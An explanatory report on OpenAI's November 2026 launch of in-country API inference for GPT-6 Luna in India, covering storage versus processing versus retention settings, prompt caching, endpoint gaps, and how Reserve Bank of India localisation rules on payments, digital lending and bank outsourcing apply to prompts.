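# OpenAI's in-country processing of API requests in India

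## What OpenAI launched in India in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI began running GPT-6 Luna, one of its AI models, on computers in India for business customers who ask for this and qualify. Companies could already have OpenAI store their saved data in India, but OpenAI did not run the model there. The same release covered Japan and Australia. It applies to the OpenAI API, through which a company's own software uses OpenAI's models, but not to ChatGPT.

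OpenAI's November 2026 launch in India changed where the company processes certain API requests. Organisations with sensitive records, especially banks, often have to account for where their data goes. The country where a provider processes data can differ from the country where it stores that data and from the country whose courts have jurisdiction over the provider. How long the provider keeps the data, if at all, is also a separate matter.

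### One request from an Indian bank

An application programming interface (API) specifies where a customer's software sends a message to OpenAI, what the message must contain and what form the reply takes. For example, a bank in Pune might want a five-line summary of a letter about a disputed card payment for the clerk who will handle it. The bank's complaints software sends OpenAI the letter, an instruction to summarise it and the name of the model over the internet, and receives the summary a few seconds later, without anyone at the bank opening a chat window.

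An endpoint is an address at which the API accepts one kind of request. OpenAI has separate endpoints for transcribing speech, making images and uploading files. The bank would use either Responses or the older Chat Completions, both of which take a prompt and return a model's answer. (OpenAI also calls each of these an API, as in "the Responses API".) The term "regional endpoint" uses the word differently, to mean the same service at an address with a country prefix, which is "in" for India. OpenAI instructs customers with a regional project to add that prefix to every request.

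Before the model processes the letter, software splits the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. OpenAI bills by the token. Two pages of English come to roughly a thousand tokens, and the same letter in Marathi would often need more.

Inference is the computation that turns those tokens into a reply. A model is a very large set of numbers in the memory of specialised chips, usually GPUs. The chips combine the numbers with the letter's tokens, calculate which token is likely to come next, add one to the reply, and start again with the longer text. A summary of a hundred tokens takes about a hundred rounds. The chips work on the letter's content in each round, so a promise about storage alone is not enough for a bank. OpenAI could keep every saved record on a disk in India and still send each letter abroad for the few seconds of inference.

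A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area that a cloud company runs and sells as a unit. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has regions in Mumbai and Hyderabad, the two Indian examples in its *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026). OpenAI uses "region" more loosely, to mean a whole country or, in Europe, the European Economic Area plus Switzerland.

### What the release covers

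In an entry dated 10 November in *Versionshinweise* (2026), the German edition of its release notes, OpenAI declared inference residency for GPT-6 Luna generally available in India, Japan and Australia. Under inference residency, OpenAI commits to handling qualifying requests and running the model on the customer's content in a chosen country. It names the country but no city, data centre or operator. The Slovak edition, *Poznámky k vydaniu* (2026), has the same terms.

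Two endpoints qualify, Responses and Chat Completions. The input can be text or images, and the output is text. The bank could therefore send its letter as typed text or as a scan, but OpenAI requires an approval for images in India in addition to the ordinary one.

In-country processing is "generally available", meaning that it has left its trial phase, but OpenAI must approve a customer for Zero Data Retention before the customer can switch it on. Zero Data Retention is a setting that restricts what OpenAI keeps of the customer's content. Once approved, the customer creates a new API project (a compartment of its account with its own settings), picks India, and selects "storage and processing".

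Indian newspapers give a later date. Business Standard reported that OpenAI made the announcement on a Thursday, and Mint (2026) dated it 12 November, which was a Thursday. OpenAI released the option in three countries on Tuesday the 10th, then announced the Indian part to the Indian market on Thursday the 12th. Later in the same article, Business Standard also refers to "the Friday announcement", which looks like a mistake.

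Nitin Bawankule, OpenAI's head of enterprise in India, explained the launch by saying that local inference "helps address a practical barrier to adoption", according to Business Standard. Mint paraphrased Bawankule as saying that some Indian businesses had put off using AI in critical operations because they need the processing to happen within the country. Business Standard expects financial technology companies to benefit because of the Reserve Bank of India's rules on local data.

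This is a seller's description of its own market, and neither newspaper names a business that had held back, but it is plausible. Bawankule had made much the same case three months earlier, in a statement that appears in eWeek's *AWS Adds GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna to Amazon Bedrock in India*. That earlier launch weakens the claim a little, because from August companies could already run two older OpenAI models in India through Amazon. This removed part of the barrier for a bank willing to buy from Amazon. OpenAI's own launch in November added a direct route and a newer model.

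### GPT-6 Luna

OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, together with a larger model, GPT-6 Sol. Luna costs a twentieth as much per token as Sol, and OpenAI intends it for large volumes of narrow tasks: summarising, extracting facts from documents and answering straightforward questions. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) placed it below Sol, which OpenAI aims at complex, repeated work such as debugging code and analysing data, and well below Astra, the flagship for the hardest problems. Luna's predecessor had the same role, and OpenAI's model page *GPT-5.6 Luna* roughly compares that earlier model to the "nano" size of the company's previous families.

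GPT-6 Luna, a small model, scored 5.4 percentage points above GPT-5.6 Luna on AutomationBench and cost 58% less per task, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026). AutomationBench tests AI agents on office workflows in areas such as sales, finance and HR. OpenAI also tested factual accuracy on real conversations in which users had flagged an error. When set to use more computation before answering, GPT-6 Luna matched the older GPT-5.6 Sol on this test at about a hundredth of the cost.

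The bank's complaint letter is close to an ideal task for such a model. In a statement quoted by Business Standard, OpenAI listed summarising documents, drafting responses and helping employees analyse information as uses for the Indian service. A bank that wants an agent to work through a complicated fraud case over several hours would more naturally choose Sol or Astra, but the Indian release includes neither.

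### From storage to inference

OpenAI first offered data residency in India on 7 May 2025. In *Introducing data residency in Asia* (2025), it offered to store customer content "at rest" in India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Customer content is what a customer sends and receives, such as prompts, files and replies. Data is at rest when it is on a disk, rather than crossing a network or being used by a chip. The option was available to eligible API customers and to new customers of ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, the versions for companies and universities. API customers chose the country when they created a project, much as in 2026, but the choice determined only where OpenAI stored the data it kept.

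On 25 November 2025 OpenAI expanded the list of regions where customers could store data. VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data* lists ten: the four Asian countries, the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Europe, Australia and the United Arab Emirates. VentureBeat said the choice applied only to data at rest, and that inference residency was still limited to the United States. That seems right for ChatGPT but may have been too narrow for the API. On an undated API help page, OpenAI told eligible customers that they could store and process data in the United States or within Europe.

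OpenAI later extended inference residency for ChatGPT to Europe and the United Arab Emirates. An early version of its help page *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* limited the Emirates to GPT-5.2, in both ChatGPT and the API. The API version of that model is dated 11 December 2025, so the arrangement is very unlikely to be older. The list has since grown, and OpenAI now names GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna for Chat Completions in the Emirates.

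OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, another of its efficient models, on 26 October 2026, but did not offer inference for it in the Emirates. The restriction "is based on where inference runs, not your location", according to OpenAI's *रिलीज़ नोट्स* (2026), the Hindi edition of its release notes. A person in Dubai can therefore use Terra, but not in a workspace whose inference has to stay in the Emirates.

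In November 2026, OpenAI launched in-country processing of API requests in India for one model, GPT-6 Luna. Business Standard quoted the company as saying the service was available "initially" for that model, which suggests that others may follow, though the wording doesn't commit OpenAI to adding any. The service in the Emirates also started with one model and the possibility of more.

### What the launch leaves out

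The launch leaves out ChatGPT, which is the omission most likely to surprise people. A company can have OpenAI store its ChatGPT conversations in India, but shortly before the launch OpenAI's help page listed only Europe, the United States and the United Arab Emirates as regions for inference. OpenAI promised there only to add more regions over time. The November release note covers only the API, and Mint reported that the offering does not automatically extend to OpenAI's other products or models. The Pune bank's complaints software can therefore send the letter for processing in India, but a clerk who pastes the same letter into ChatGPT has no such commitment from OpenAI, even in a workspace with Indian storage.

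Whether a customer can keep API data in India depends on both the model and the endpoint. OpenAI offers residency for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra only in the United States and Europe, so a customer using those models cannot even store data in India. GPT-6 Luna is the only model OpenAI lists for its Decisions API, but OpenAI lists only the United States and Europe for regional processing of those requests. A developer who chose GPT-6 Luna and India could therefore still send the bank's letter abroad by using that endpoint. Speech, image generation and batch jobs (large sets of requests that do not need an immediate response) also fall outside the two endpoints in the release note.

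There is no sign that OpenAI has added a second model in India since. Its next major release, a week later on 17 November, consisted of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), with no new Luna.

The API documentation is poor evidence of whether there was an extension, although one should appear there. On 23 November, almost two weeks after the launch, it still listed India, Japan and Australia as regions with storage but no processing. Most likely, OpenAI had not updated the page. The page also lacked the two GPT-6.2 models, though OpenAI may not offer residency for them. The release note, by contrast, is specific and agrees with what the company told the Indian press.

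The lag still matters to customers because OpenAI promises inference in the chosen region only for regions that its documentation marks as supporting it. For other regions, it reserves the right to process and temporarily store customer content outside the region. A bank that read the page in late November had good reason to ask for the Indian commitment in its contract.

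## What stays in India when a request is sent

A bank whose contract reads "our data stays in India" would be unsure what it had bought, because a customer can have any one of storage in India, processing in India and short retention without the other two.

### Storage, inference and retention

Storage residency concerns where OpenAI keeps any customer data it saves. In its API documentation, OpenAI promises to store customer content in the chosen region "to the extent the endpoint requires data persistence to function". Inference residency is the commitment to run the model in the chosen country, and it applies whether or not OpenAI saves anything afterwards.

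Retention is how long OpenAI keeps content, in any country. OpenAI keeps some content in abuse monitoring logs, which help it find customers who break its usage policies. By default, these logs can hold prompts and replies for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. OpenAI also keeps application state, which is data that a feature needs later, such as an uploaded file or the earlier turns of a conversation. Some of it expires within minutes, and some lasts until the customer deletes it.

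Customers can ask OpenAI to approve either of two stricter settings, both of which have exceptions. Modified Abuse Monitoring (MAM) keeps customer content out of the abuse logs but still lets every feature save application state. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) also keeps content out of the logs, and it stops the Responses and Chat Completions endpoints from saving replies, even if the request is set to save them.

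An Indian company could end up with any of these combinations:

| Project settings | Storage in India | Model runs in India | How long OpenAI keeps a request sent through Responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No region, default retention | No commitment | No commitment | Up to 30 days in abuse logs, and at least 30 days as a saved reply |
| No region, ZDR | No commitment | No commitment | Not after the request, with exceptions |
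| India for storage only, MAM | Yes | No commitment | At least 30 days as a saved reply |
| India for storage and processing, ZDR, GPT-6 Luna | Yes, for anything OpenAI saves | Yes | Not after the request, with exceptions |

Zero data retention (ZDR) without a selected region protects a company against a leak of stored data better than storage in India does, because OpenAI stores almost nothing. But OpenAI can still run the model in any country.

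### Customer content and system data

Both residency commitments cover only customer content, which includes both input and output under OpenAI's *Business terms*. If the Pune bank asks for a summary of a loan application, the commitments cover the text of the application, the instruction and the summary.

System data is account and usage data without customer content. It includes the profiles of employees who log in, usage statistics, billing records and support requests. OpenAI may process and store this data outside India.

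Some system data could reveal more than a bank expects. A customer can send a schema to make the model reply in a fixed form. The schema lists the fields to fill in, such as a loan's borrower, amount and collateral, and sometimes the values allowed in each. OpenAI counts the schema as system data, so if the bank listed its corporate borrowers by name as allowed values, those names would fall outside the residency commitment.

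Support requests carry a similar risk. An employee who wants to know why a summary went wrong might paste part of the loan application into a ticket. OpenAI's July list of sub-processors (outside companies that handle customer data for it) includes support contractors in the Philippines, the United States and other countries (OpenAI, 2026). These contractors see only what the customer chooses to share, so the bank can solve this problem with a rule for its own staff.

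### Setting up an Indian project

The bank has to start with OpenAI's sales team. For any region outside the United States, OpenAI requires approval for its abuse monitoring controls and a signed Modified Retention amendment to the contract. After approval, a data retention tab appears in the bank's account settings, where an administrator can turn on ZDR for the whole organisation or for individual projects. The bank can create its Indian project with storage and processing only after that.

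After approval, an administrator can still set a project's retention control to "None", which turns off both ZDR and MAM for that project even if the rest of the organisation uses them. The bank should therefore check each project's setting.

OpenAI has published two different conditions for India. Its release note of 10 November requires Zero Data Retention (ZDR) to be approved and active, as does the note's Slovak edition. Its API documentation of 23 November allowed either ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring (MAM). The two documents probably describe different options. The documentation still listed India as a region for storage only, for which MAM is enough. The release note covers running the model in India, which requires ZDR.

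OpenAI accepts Modified Abuse Monitoring (MAM) for regional processing in Europe and the United Arab Emirates, but it seems to have set a stricter condition for India, Japan and Australia. It has not explained why. A bank with MAM should assume that it can store data in India but cannot yet have the model run there.

The outdated "storage only" listing for India had not changed since 6 November, four days before OpenAI launched the service. If OpenAI had since withdrawn the service, it would more likely have changed the release note, which still listed the service as generally available.

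### From the bank to the model

Suppose the bank wants a one-page summary of a food wholesaler's twelve-page loan application, which arrives as a PDF. The bank would do well to extract the text on its own server. OpenAI offers Indian processing for text and image input, but its release note does not mention document files. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT may extract text from PDF and Word files outside the region even with inference residency. That page does not govern the API, but it is a reason not to assume that a PDF would be treated the same way as plain text.

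The bank's software sends the text, about 6,000 tokens, to in.api.openai.com. OpenAI doesn't explain what happens if software mistakenly sends a request to the ordinary address with a key from an Indian project. The request might fail or go through without the regional handling. The bank can stop such requests by blocking the ordinary address on its own network.

OpenAI also says a customer without a regional project can choose the region for a single request by adding the prefix, but its examples are for the United States and Europe. For India, the release note describes only the route through a regional project, so that route is safer.

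**Decryption.** The application travels under TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic. A computer at the other end has to decrypt it, which makes the whole text readable there. For the American and European addresses, OpenAI uses a service from the network company Cloudflare to ensure that decryption happens inside the region. It gives no such assurance for the Indian address.

OpenAI also leaves the Emirates out of the assurance, even though the same page lists the Emirates as a region with processing. So the page being out of date does not fully explain this gap, and adding India to the processing list would not necessarily show where decryption happens.

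OpenAI's July list gives a general rule that Cloudflare processes data at the data centre closest to the end user. For a server in Pune, that data centre is probably in India, but the rule doesn't guarantee it, because it is based on distance rather than national borders and internet traffic does not always take the shortest path. In the release note, however, OpenAI commits to handling the request, as well as running the model, in the chosen country. A bank could fairly read this as including decryption, but OpenAI has not said so explicitly, and the bank should ask for confirmation in writing.

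**Authentication and routing.** OpenAI next checks the project's key and passes the request to a machine that can handle it. On its ChatGPT help page, OpenAI warns that authentication and routing may take place outside the region. The API release note places request processing in India without this exception, so OpenAI appears to promise more for the API than for ChatGPT. It is unclear how much more, because OpenAI does not list which steps count as request processing.

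**Safety checks.** Automated systems examine the request for misuse. Under ZDR, they judge each interaction by itself, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI does not say where they run. The Indian commitment arguably covers them, because they have to read the loan application, and a classifier that reads text is usually a model performing inference. But the result of a check, such as the label "possible fraud, low severity", may contain no customer content, in which case it would count as system data and OpenAI could send it abroad.

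**Model computation.** OpenAI clearly says this step happens in India, where GPT-6 Luna reads the application and writes the summary on local chips. Microsoft may operate them. It was the only cloud infrastructure supplier that OpenAI listed in India in July, but the list may have changed by the launch four months later.

### From the model back to the bank

As the model reads the application, it calculates intermediate results, called key-value states, which let it refer back to earlier tokens. OpenAI can save these in a **prompt cache** for reuse. If the bank opens every request with the same ten pages of lending policy, the model doesn't have to process them again each time. Caching is on by default for openings of at least 1,024 tokens.

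OpenAI's guide to prompt caching explains that the company saves the key-value states, not the text, and may keep them encrypted on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours. The bank cannot clear the cache manually. For GPT-6 Luna, ZDR does not remove the cache, so some data is still retained. Because the saved states come from the borrower's data, a cautious bank would treat them as sensitive.

OpenAI does not explicitly say that the cache is in India, but it should be if the model ran there. The cached states stay on the machines that ran the model, and OpenAI does not reuse them across regional processing boundaries. Customers with regional storage but not regional processing have less protection. OpenAI warns them that extended caching may involve processing and temporary storage outside the region.

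The bank can also keep the application out of the cache. By default, OpenAI saves everything up to the end of the latest message, which would include the borrower's details. In a mode called explicit caching, the bank marks where saving should stop, which could be between the lending policy and the application. If it sets no mark in this mode, OpenAI caches nothing from that request.

OpenAI returns the summary to the bank's software over an encrypted connection. Its residency commitment excludes any transfer that results from the location of the customer's own systems, so if the bank runs its loan software on a server in Singapore, the summary goes to Singapore.

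OpenAI normally saves replies from the Responses endpoint for at least 30 days, but ZDR prevents this. Background mode lets software start a long task and collect the answer later, so OpenAI writes the reply to disk for roughly ten minutes. OpenAI mentions no exemption from this for customers with ZDR. The bank can avoid background mode because a short loan summary doesn't need it.

Under ZDR, neither the application nor the summary enters the abuse monitoring logs. This may be why OpenAI requires approved controls for every region outside the United States. With ordinary logs, it would have to store 30 days of customer content in each country or break its promise to store data locally.

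To bill the bank, OpenAI needs a record of roughly 6,000 input tokens and a few hundred output tokens under the bank's account. That record is system data and may leave India. It shows how much the bank uses the service and when, but contains nothing about the wholesaler. OpenAI also uses Snowflake, a data-warehousing company, to process customer data in the United States, but exempts API customers where they use ZDR.

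### What "stored in India" means when OpenAI saves almost nothing

OpenAI told the Indian press that "supported customer content is also stored in-country", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI to process API data, run AI inference locally for Indian companies*. With ZDR on, OpenAI stores almost nothing from the loan summary request, so the phrase can only mean that whatever it does save, in this case the cache, will be in India.

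In-country storage matters more for features that save content. Even with ZDR, the Files and Conversations endpoints save content, as do vector stores, which hold indexed documents that a model can search. OpenAI keeps this content until the customer deletes it. Suppose the bank uploads 2,000 old loan files so that the model can compare a new application with earlier ones. OpenAI would store those files in India until the bank deleted them, even though the bank believes its account has zero retention.

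Such files would also fall outside OpenAI's November launch, since OpenAI has not extended Indian processing to indexing uploaded documents. A bank that wants the model to use old loan files can keep them in its own database and include the relevant passages in each request. This takes more engineering, but everything then passes through an endpoint the commitment covers.

Under MAM, the bank could let OpenAI save each reply and pick up the conversation later. It cannot do this through Responses under ZDR, which it apparently needs for the model to run in India. This hardly matters for a loan summary, since the bank will file the summary itself. It matters more for an assistant that talks to a customer over several days, because the bank would have to store the conversation and send it again with each new message.

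### Detecting misuse without the logs

OpenAI keeps logs by default because some misuse is hard to see in a single request. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest that someone is attempting a cyberattack. Under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI doesn't keep the history it would need to connect them.

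OpenAI and Anthropic have handled this conflict differently. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic was requiring business customers to accept 30 days of retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic soon announced a softer arrangement, in which companies with zero-retention policies would hold the data themselves. OpenAI chose to keep offering ZDR and build a monitoring system, Private Safety Processing, that would work with it.

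Under this system, a customer with ZDR keeps its prompts and replies on storage it controls. OpenAI's automated systems search that history for patterns across related requests. If they find one, OpenAI receives a short signal giving the type of problem and its severity. Its staff do not see the content, even after an alert. The customer gets the full alert and decides whether to share the content, for instance to appeal. OpenAI has also worked on a version in which OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with keys the customer holds.

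OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August and planned to begin a wider release in September. By November, its API documentation listed the combination with ZDR, which had its own technical requirements. For an Indian bank, the system would bring back the question of stored data, which ZDR had mostly removed. A history of loan applications would again be kept, perhaps in the bank's own storage in Mumbai, and OpenAI's systems would have to read it. OpenAI does not name the country where they would read it in either the August announcement or the API documentation. If they read it in the United States, the text would leave India.

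Nothing in the release note obliges Indian customers to use Private Safety Processing, and OpenAI presented it as a measure for frontier models, which GPT-6 Luna is not. But OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR or MAM from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. It has two replacements:

- **Private Retention with Private Safety Processing.** OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted abuse logs on infrastructure that it manages. Its staff do not review the content unless the law requires them to.
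- **Safety Retention.** OpenAI can impose this if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and people may read it. For other content, retention does not change.

It is unclear how either replacement would affect an Indian project. For Europe, OpenAI accepts both as a basis for data residency. For India it accepts only MAM or ZDR, and for Indian processing only ZDR. Read strictly, these rules mean that a bank that lost ZDR for GPT-6 Luna would also lose its Indian processing. OpenAI does not say what would happen next, or where it would store the encrypted logs or the flagged content. This is unlikely to affect a bank that summarises loan applications, but the decision would be OpenAI's, so the bank should find out beforehand whether its requests would stop or move abroad.

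OpenAI also makes customers with ZDR or MAM responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. If someone stole the bank's API key and used it to write phishing emails, OpenAI's automated checks might catch a single message, but OpenAI would have no ordinary log of prompts to help the bank work out what happened. The bank therefore needs its own record of the requests it sends, and it must store that record itself if it wants it kept in India.

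OpenAI keeps suspected images of child sexual abuse whatever the customer's retention setting. It scans image and file inputs when they arrive and holds any flagged image for a person to review, because US law requires the company to report apparent abuse material. The plain text of a loan application cannot trigger this, but a scanned identity document could in principle be flagged by mistake. OpenAI doesn't name the country where it keeps or reviews such images. In July, it listed content-moderation contractors in the Philippines, the United States and Canada, but none in India, so a flagged image would probably leave the country.

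### Web search, outside tools, travel and the Decisions API

**Web search.** The Responses endpoint lets the model search the web. If the bank turned this on for the loan summary, the model might look up the wholesaler by name to check for court cases or unpaid debts. OpenAI lists web search as eligible for data residency, but its commitments do not cover other companies' services, which handle any data they receive under their own policies. A search query that combines a company's name with "loan default" could reveal a lot, even if the rest of the application stayed in India.

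OpenAI's search tool has a mode without live internet access, in which it uses only cached material. That should keep queries away from outside sites, but OpenAI does not say where the search itself runs. The setting has no effect in preview versions of the tool, which behave as if live access were on. OpenAI also does not mention tools in the release note, so the bank would have to ask whether Indian processing covers requests in which the model searches.

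The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect a model to tools on remote servers. The bank might use it to let the model fetch a credit score. The model would send the wholesaler's details to the tool's server and use the score it returns. Those details stay in India if the bank runs the server in Mumbai, but they go to Virginia if a vendor runs it there, and OpenAI's Indian commitment doesn't change that. Under OpenAI's services agreement, the vendor's own terms also apply when the customer chooses to use a third-party service.

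Suppose a loan officer opens the bank's software in Singapore. If the software runs on the server in Pune, OpenAI still receives the request from Pune, and the bank sends the summary on to Singapore. If the officer's laptop contacted OpenAI directly, Cloudflare's closest data centre would probably be in Singapore. Without a promise of decryption in India, the application might then become readable in Singapore on its way to the model, though the model would still run in India. The bank can avoid this by sending all requests through its own server, which most banks would want to do anyway to keep the project's key off laptops.

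**The Decisions API** uses GPT-6 Luna but has no listed processing in India. OpenAI lists it as available in all its API regions, which suggests that the Indian address would accept the request. But OpenAI warns that availability in a region does not imply inference there.

The listing for the Decisions API might have been out of date, like the India entry, but this is unlikely because the release note omits the endpoint. OpenAI does not say whether an Indian project would reject a Decisions request. If the project accepted the request, the loan application could go abroad with no error to alert the developer. The bank can prevent this by limiting its software to the Responses and Chat Completions endpoints.

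## Which Indian rules require data to stay in the country

Indian law often requires companies to store data in India but rarely forbids processing it abroad. Most businesses that might want OpenAI's Indian service could therefore already use a model in another country, though in some sectors the data had to be deleted there within a day. Processing requests in India removes that condition. It makes a larger legal difference to stockbrokers and other securities firms, whose regulator has required them to process cloud data inside India.

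### Four kinds of localisation rule

Data localisation is a legal requirement to store or process certain data inside a country. Localisation rules differ in how much they forbid.

The mildest kind of rule requires a company to keep a copy of certain data in India. The company can also hold and use the data elsewhere, as long as the Indian copy is complete. For example, under the Companies (Accounts) Rules, an Indian company that keeps its books on a server in Dublin must back them up every day on a server in India. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI, 2025), the country's central bank, sets a similar rule in its outsourcing directions for commercial banks. If a bank sends work such as document processing to a foreign firm, the original records must stay in India.

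The RBI's rules for payments and digital lending require companies to store data only in India. A company cannot keep a copy abroad, but it may still be able to send the data out briefly for processing.

A company required to process data only in India could not send a prompt to a model in Virginia, even briefly and even if nobody there saved anything.

A government can also restrict transfers abroad by naming countries where data may not be sent or setting conditions for sending it. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 mostly takes this approach.

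Local inference is most useful under a processing rule, because the company then needs a model that runs in India. Under a storage rule, it means the company doesn't have to ensure that foreign copies are deleted on time. Under a transfer restriction, its usefulness depends on where the model would otherwise run. Under a copy rule, it makes no legal difference.

### The argument behind the launch

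The commercial case for OpenAI's service comes down to four steps:

1. Indian rules require certain data to stay in India.
2. Companies' prompts contain such data.
3. A model that runs abroad takes the data out of India.
4. Those companies therefore cannot use a model that runs abroad, and local inference removes the barrier.

Business Standard reported that the RBI had mandated local processing as well as local storage, which is the strongest version of the claim that data must stay in India. If that were right, any bank that puts customer records in its prompts would need in-country inference. Foreign inference does take data out of India, but "stay in India" could describe several kinds of rule, and a rule requires in-country inference only if it makes processing abroad illegal.

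A legal memo from 2024 may well cite an RBI circular that no longer exists, although the duty itself has often survived under a new number. On 28 November 2025 the RBI condensed more than 9,000 circulars into 238 Master Directions, each for one function and one type of institution, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026). In July 2026 it replaced another 628 circulars with 64 directions on supervision, which it described as consolidated "as is", according to Lexplosion's *RBI issues Reserve Bank of India (Non-Banking Financial Companies – Miscellaneous) Supervisory Directions, 2026*.

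### Payments

India's best-known localisation rule covers payment data, and it is probably the one Business Standard had in mind. The Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data*, a circular of 6 April 2018, gave payment system operators six months to ensure that all their payment data was stored only in India. The RBI said it needed "unfettered supervisory access" to data held by the operators and their suppliers.

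That purpose concerns records, and an inspector can read a complete record on an Indian server whether or not a foreign computer handled a copy for a few seconds. The RBI has been strict about storage. In 2021 it stopped American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from signing up new customers in India because they had not complied.

Under the Reserve Bank of India's 2019 FAQ, *Storage of Payment System Data*, which shares the circular's title, there is "no bar" on processing payment transactions outside India, provided that the operator deletes the data abroad and brings it back to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is earlier. The FAQ also allows a few exceptions to the storage rule. For a cross-border payment, an operator may keep a copy of the domestic part abroad. Foreign banks that already had permission to store banking data abroad may continue to do so, but not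 for domestic payments.

Business Standard's statement is wrong for payments, because the RBI requires payment data to be stored in India but allows it to be processed abroad. The newspaper may have conflated storage with processing.

The permission may not cover AI, however. It applies to "processing of payment transactions", by which the RBI in 2019 presumably meant steps such as authorising and clearing a payment. Using a model to summarise a complaint about a payment is a different activity. The closest passage concerns related work such as chargebacks, in which a card customer disputes a payment and asks for the money back. The RBI allows operators to access the data stored in India at any time for this work, but not to keep the data abroad throughout the dispute period.

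A company could reasonably read the RBI's permission as letting foreign software fetch a record, work on it and keep nothing. A stricter reading is that the permission covers only payments and the steps that go with them, not a summary made for a clerk's convenience. The lenient reading fits the circular's purpose better, but a payments firm that wrongly relies on it would have to explain itself to the regulator that licenses it, so it has good reason to pay to avoid that risk.

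It is also unclear how many prompts contain payment data in the RBI's sense. The rule covers information that a firm collects, sends or processes as part of a payment message or instruction, including names, account details, passwords, amounts and timestamps. A file exported from the payment system is clearly covered. A customer's complaint letter may repeat the account number and the amount, but it is not part of a payment message. The rule applies to every bank operating in India, as well as to payment gateways and outside vendors, so a firm cannot avoid it by having a supplier send the prompt.

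An Indian payment aggregator, which collects payments on behalf of online shops, might use a model to sort disputes by type, with the transaction record included in each prompt. If the model ran abroad under OpenAI's default settings, the record could stay in the abuse monitoring logs far past the RBI's 24-hour deadline. Zero data retention (ZDR) would keep the record out of those logs, but the prompt cache can last the full 24 hours, which leaves no margin. The RBI has not said whether it would count the cache's intermediate numbers as payment data, but the firm could avoid the question by keeping transaction records out of the cache.

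If the lenient reading is right, this firm could therefore use foreign inference under certain conditions, which it met mainly through the retention setting. With local inference, the deadline no longer matters because any data OpenAI keeps is already in India, and neither does the dispute over what "processing" means.

The 2018 rule appears to still be in force after this autumn's changes. NDTV Profit's *RBI Consolidates Cybersecurity Rules, Prescribes New Safeguards For Non-Bank Payment Firms* describes a direction of 5 November that merged earlier instructions on system audits and on suppliers of ATM software. On 27 November the RBI replaced 25 circulars on card payments, according to Mint's *RBI consolidates 25 card payment circulars into one framework*. Those circulars included limits on storing card data, but these limits stop merchants from saving customers' card numbers and are separate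 from the 2018 rule. Neither article lists the 2018 rule among the replaced instructions.

### Digital lending

The RBI defines digital lending as a remote and largely automated process, from finding the customer to recovering the loan. Its data location rule for digital lending resembles the one for payments. The earlier guidelines required lenders to store lending data only in India and did not expressly permit them to process it elsewhere. The Digital Lending Directions, which the Reserve Bank of India (2025) issued on 8 May 2025, added that permission, according to the law firm AZB & Partners (2025).

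The RBI has since moved these rules into separate directions for each type of lender. The rules for non-bank lenders are now in its directions on credit facilities (Reserve Bank of India, 2025), last updated on 15 July 2026. The lender must ensure that all data is stored on servers in India. Anyone who processes the data abroad has 24 hours to bring it back to India and delete the copy abroad.

This rule covers "all data", including routine data, so the lender cannot argue that a prompt falls outside the definition, though the payments firm might.

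Suppose a non-bank lender in Jaipur makes small loans through an app and wants a model to read the text of an applicant's bank statements and write a half-page note for the credit officer. Although the prompt is full of borrower data, the lender could already have used a model abroad, as long as OpenAI deleted the statements within 24 hours. Zero data retention (ZDR) would meet this condition, except for the cache. The note comes back to the lender's server in India.

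Local inference makes compliance easier to prove. The lender's chief compliance officer, or another official chosen by the board, has to certify to the RBI that its lending apps collect and store data according to the rules. If the lender used a model abroad, the officer would need to know what OpenAI deleted and when before signing. With an Indian project, the officer still relies on OpenAI's assurances but has no deletion deadline to track.

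The lender must also follow the RBI's outsourcing directions for non-bank lenders. According to *RBI’s Outsourcing Directions, 2025*, by the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva, a lender using an offshore supplier must preserve the RBI's inspection rights, keep records accessible in India, and ensure that foreign regulators do not get Indian customers' data merely because the supplier processes it in their country. Local inference should help the lender meet the last of these duties.

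### Banks and their suppliers

The main rules on commercial banks' use of outside providers are the Reserve Bank of India's outsourcing directions of 28 November 2025, which do not prohibit foreign suppliers. In the chapter on IT services, the Reserve Bank tells a bank that hires a supplier in another country to monitor political and legal conditions there, specify the governing law, make sure that records remain available if the supplier goes bankrupt, and secure the right to audit.

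The bank's contract with its supplier has to provide for "storage of data only in India (as applicable) as per extant regulatory requirements". The words "as applicable" limit this to storage rules that already apply, such as the one for payments. The clause requires the bank to pass those rules on to its supplier, but it doesn't create a new one, and it covers only storage.

The conditions for foreign suppliers depend on where the supplier is based, not where its computers are. If a bank's contract is with an OpenAI company outside India, those conditions apply even when the model runs in Mumbai or Hyderabad, though local inference makes some of them easier to satisfy.

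The chapter covers only "material" outsourcing of IT services. A service is material if its failure could significantly affect the bank's operations, or if the theft or loss of customer information could materially affect customers.

Suppose the bank in Pune wants to turn its 60-page travel and expenses policy into a two-page guide for staff. The prompt contains no customer information or payment data, and if the model failed, someone would write the guide by hand. The outsourcing chapter on IT services almost certainly does not apply, and neither do the rules on payments and lending. The bank could always have sent this document to a model in the United States, so if it didn't, it was choosing to avoid foreign inference.

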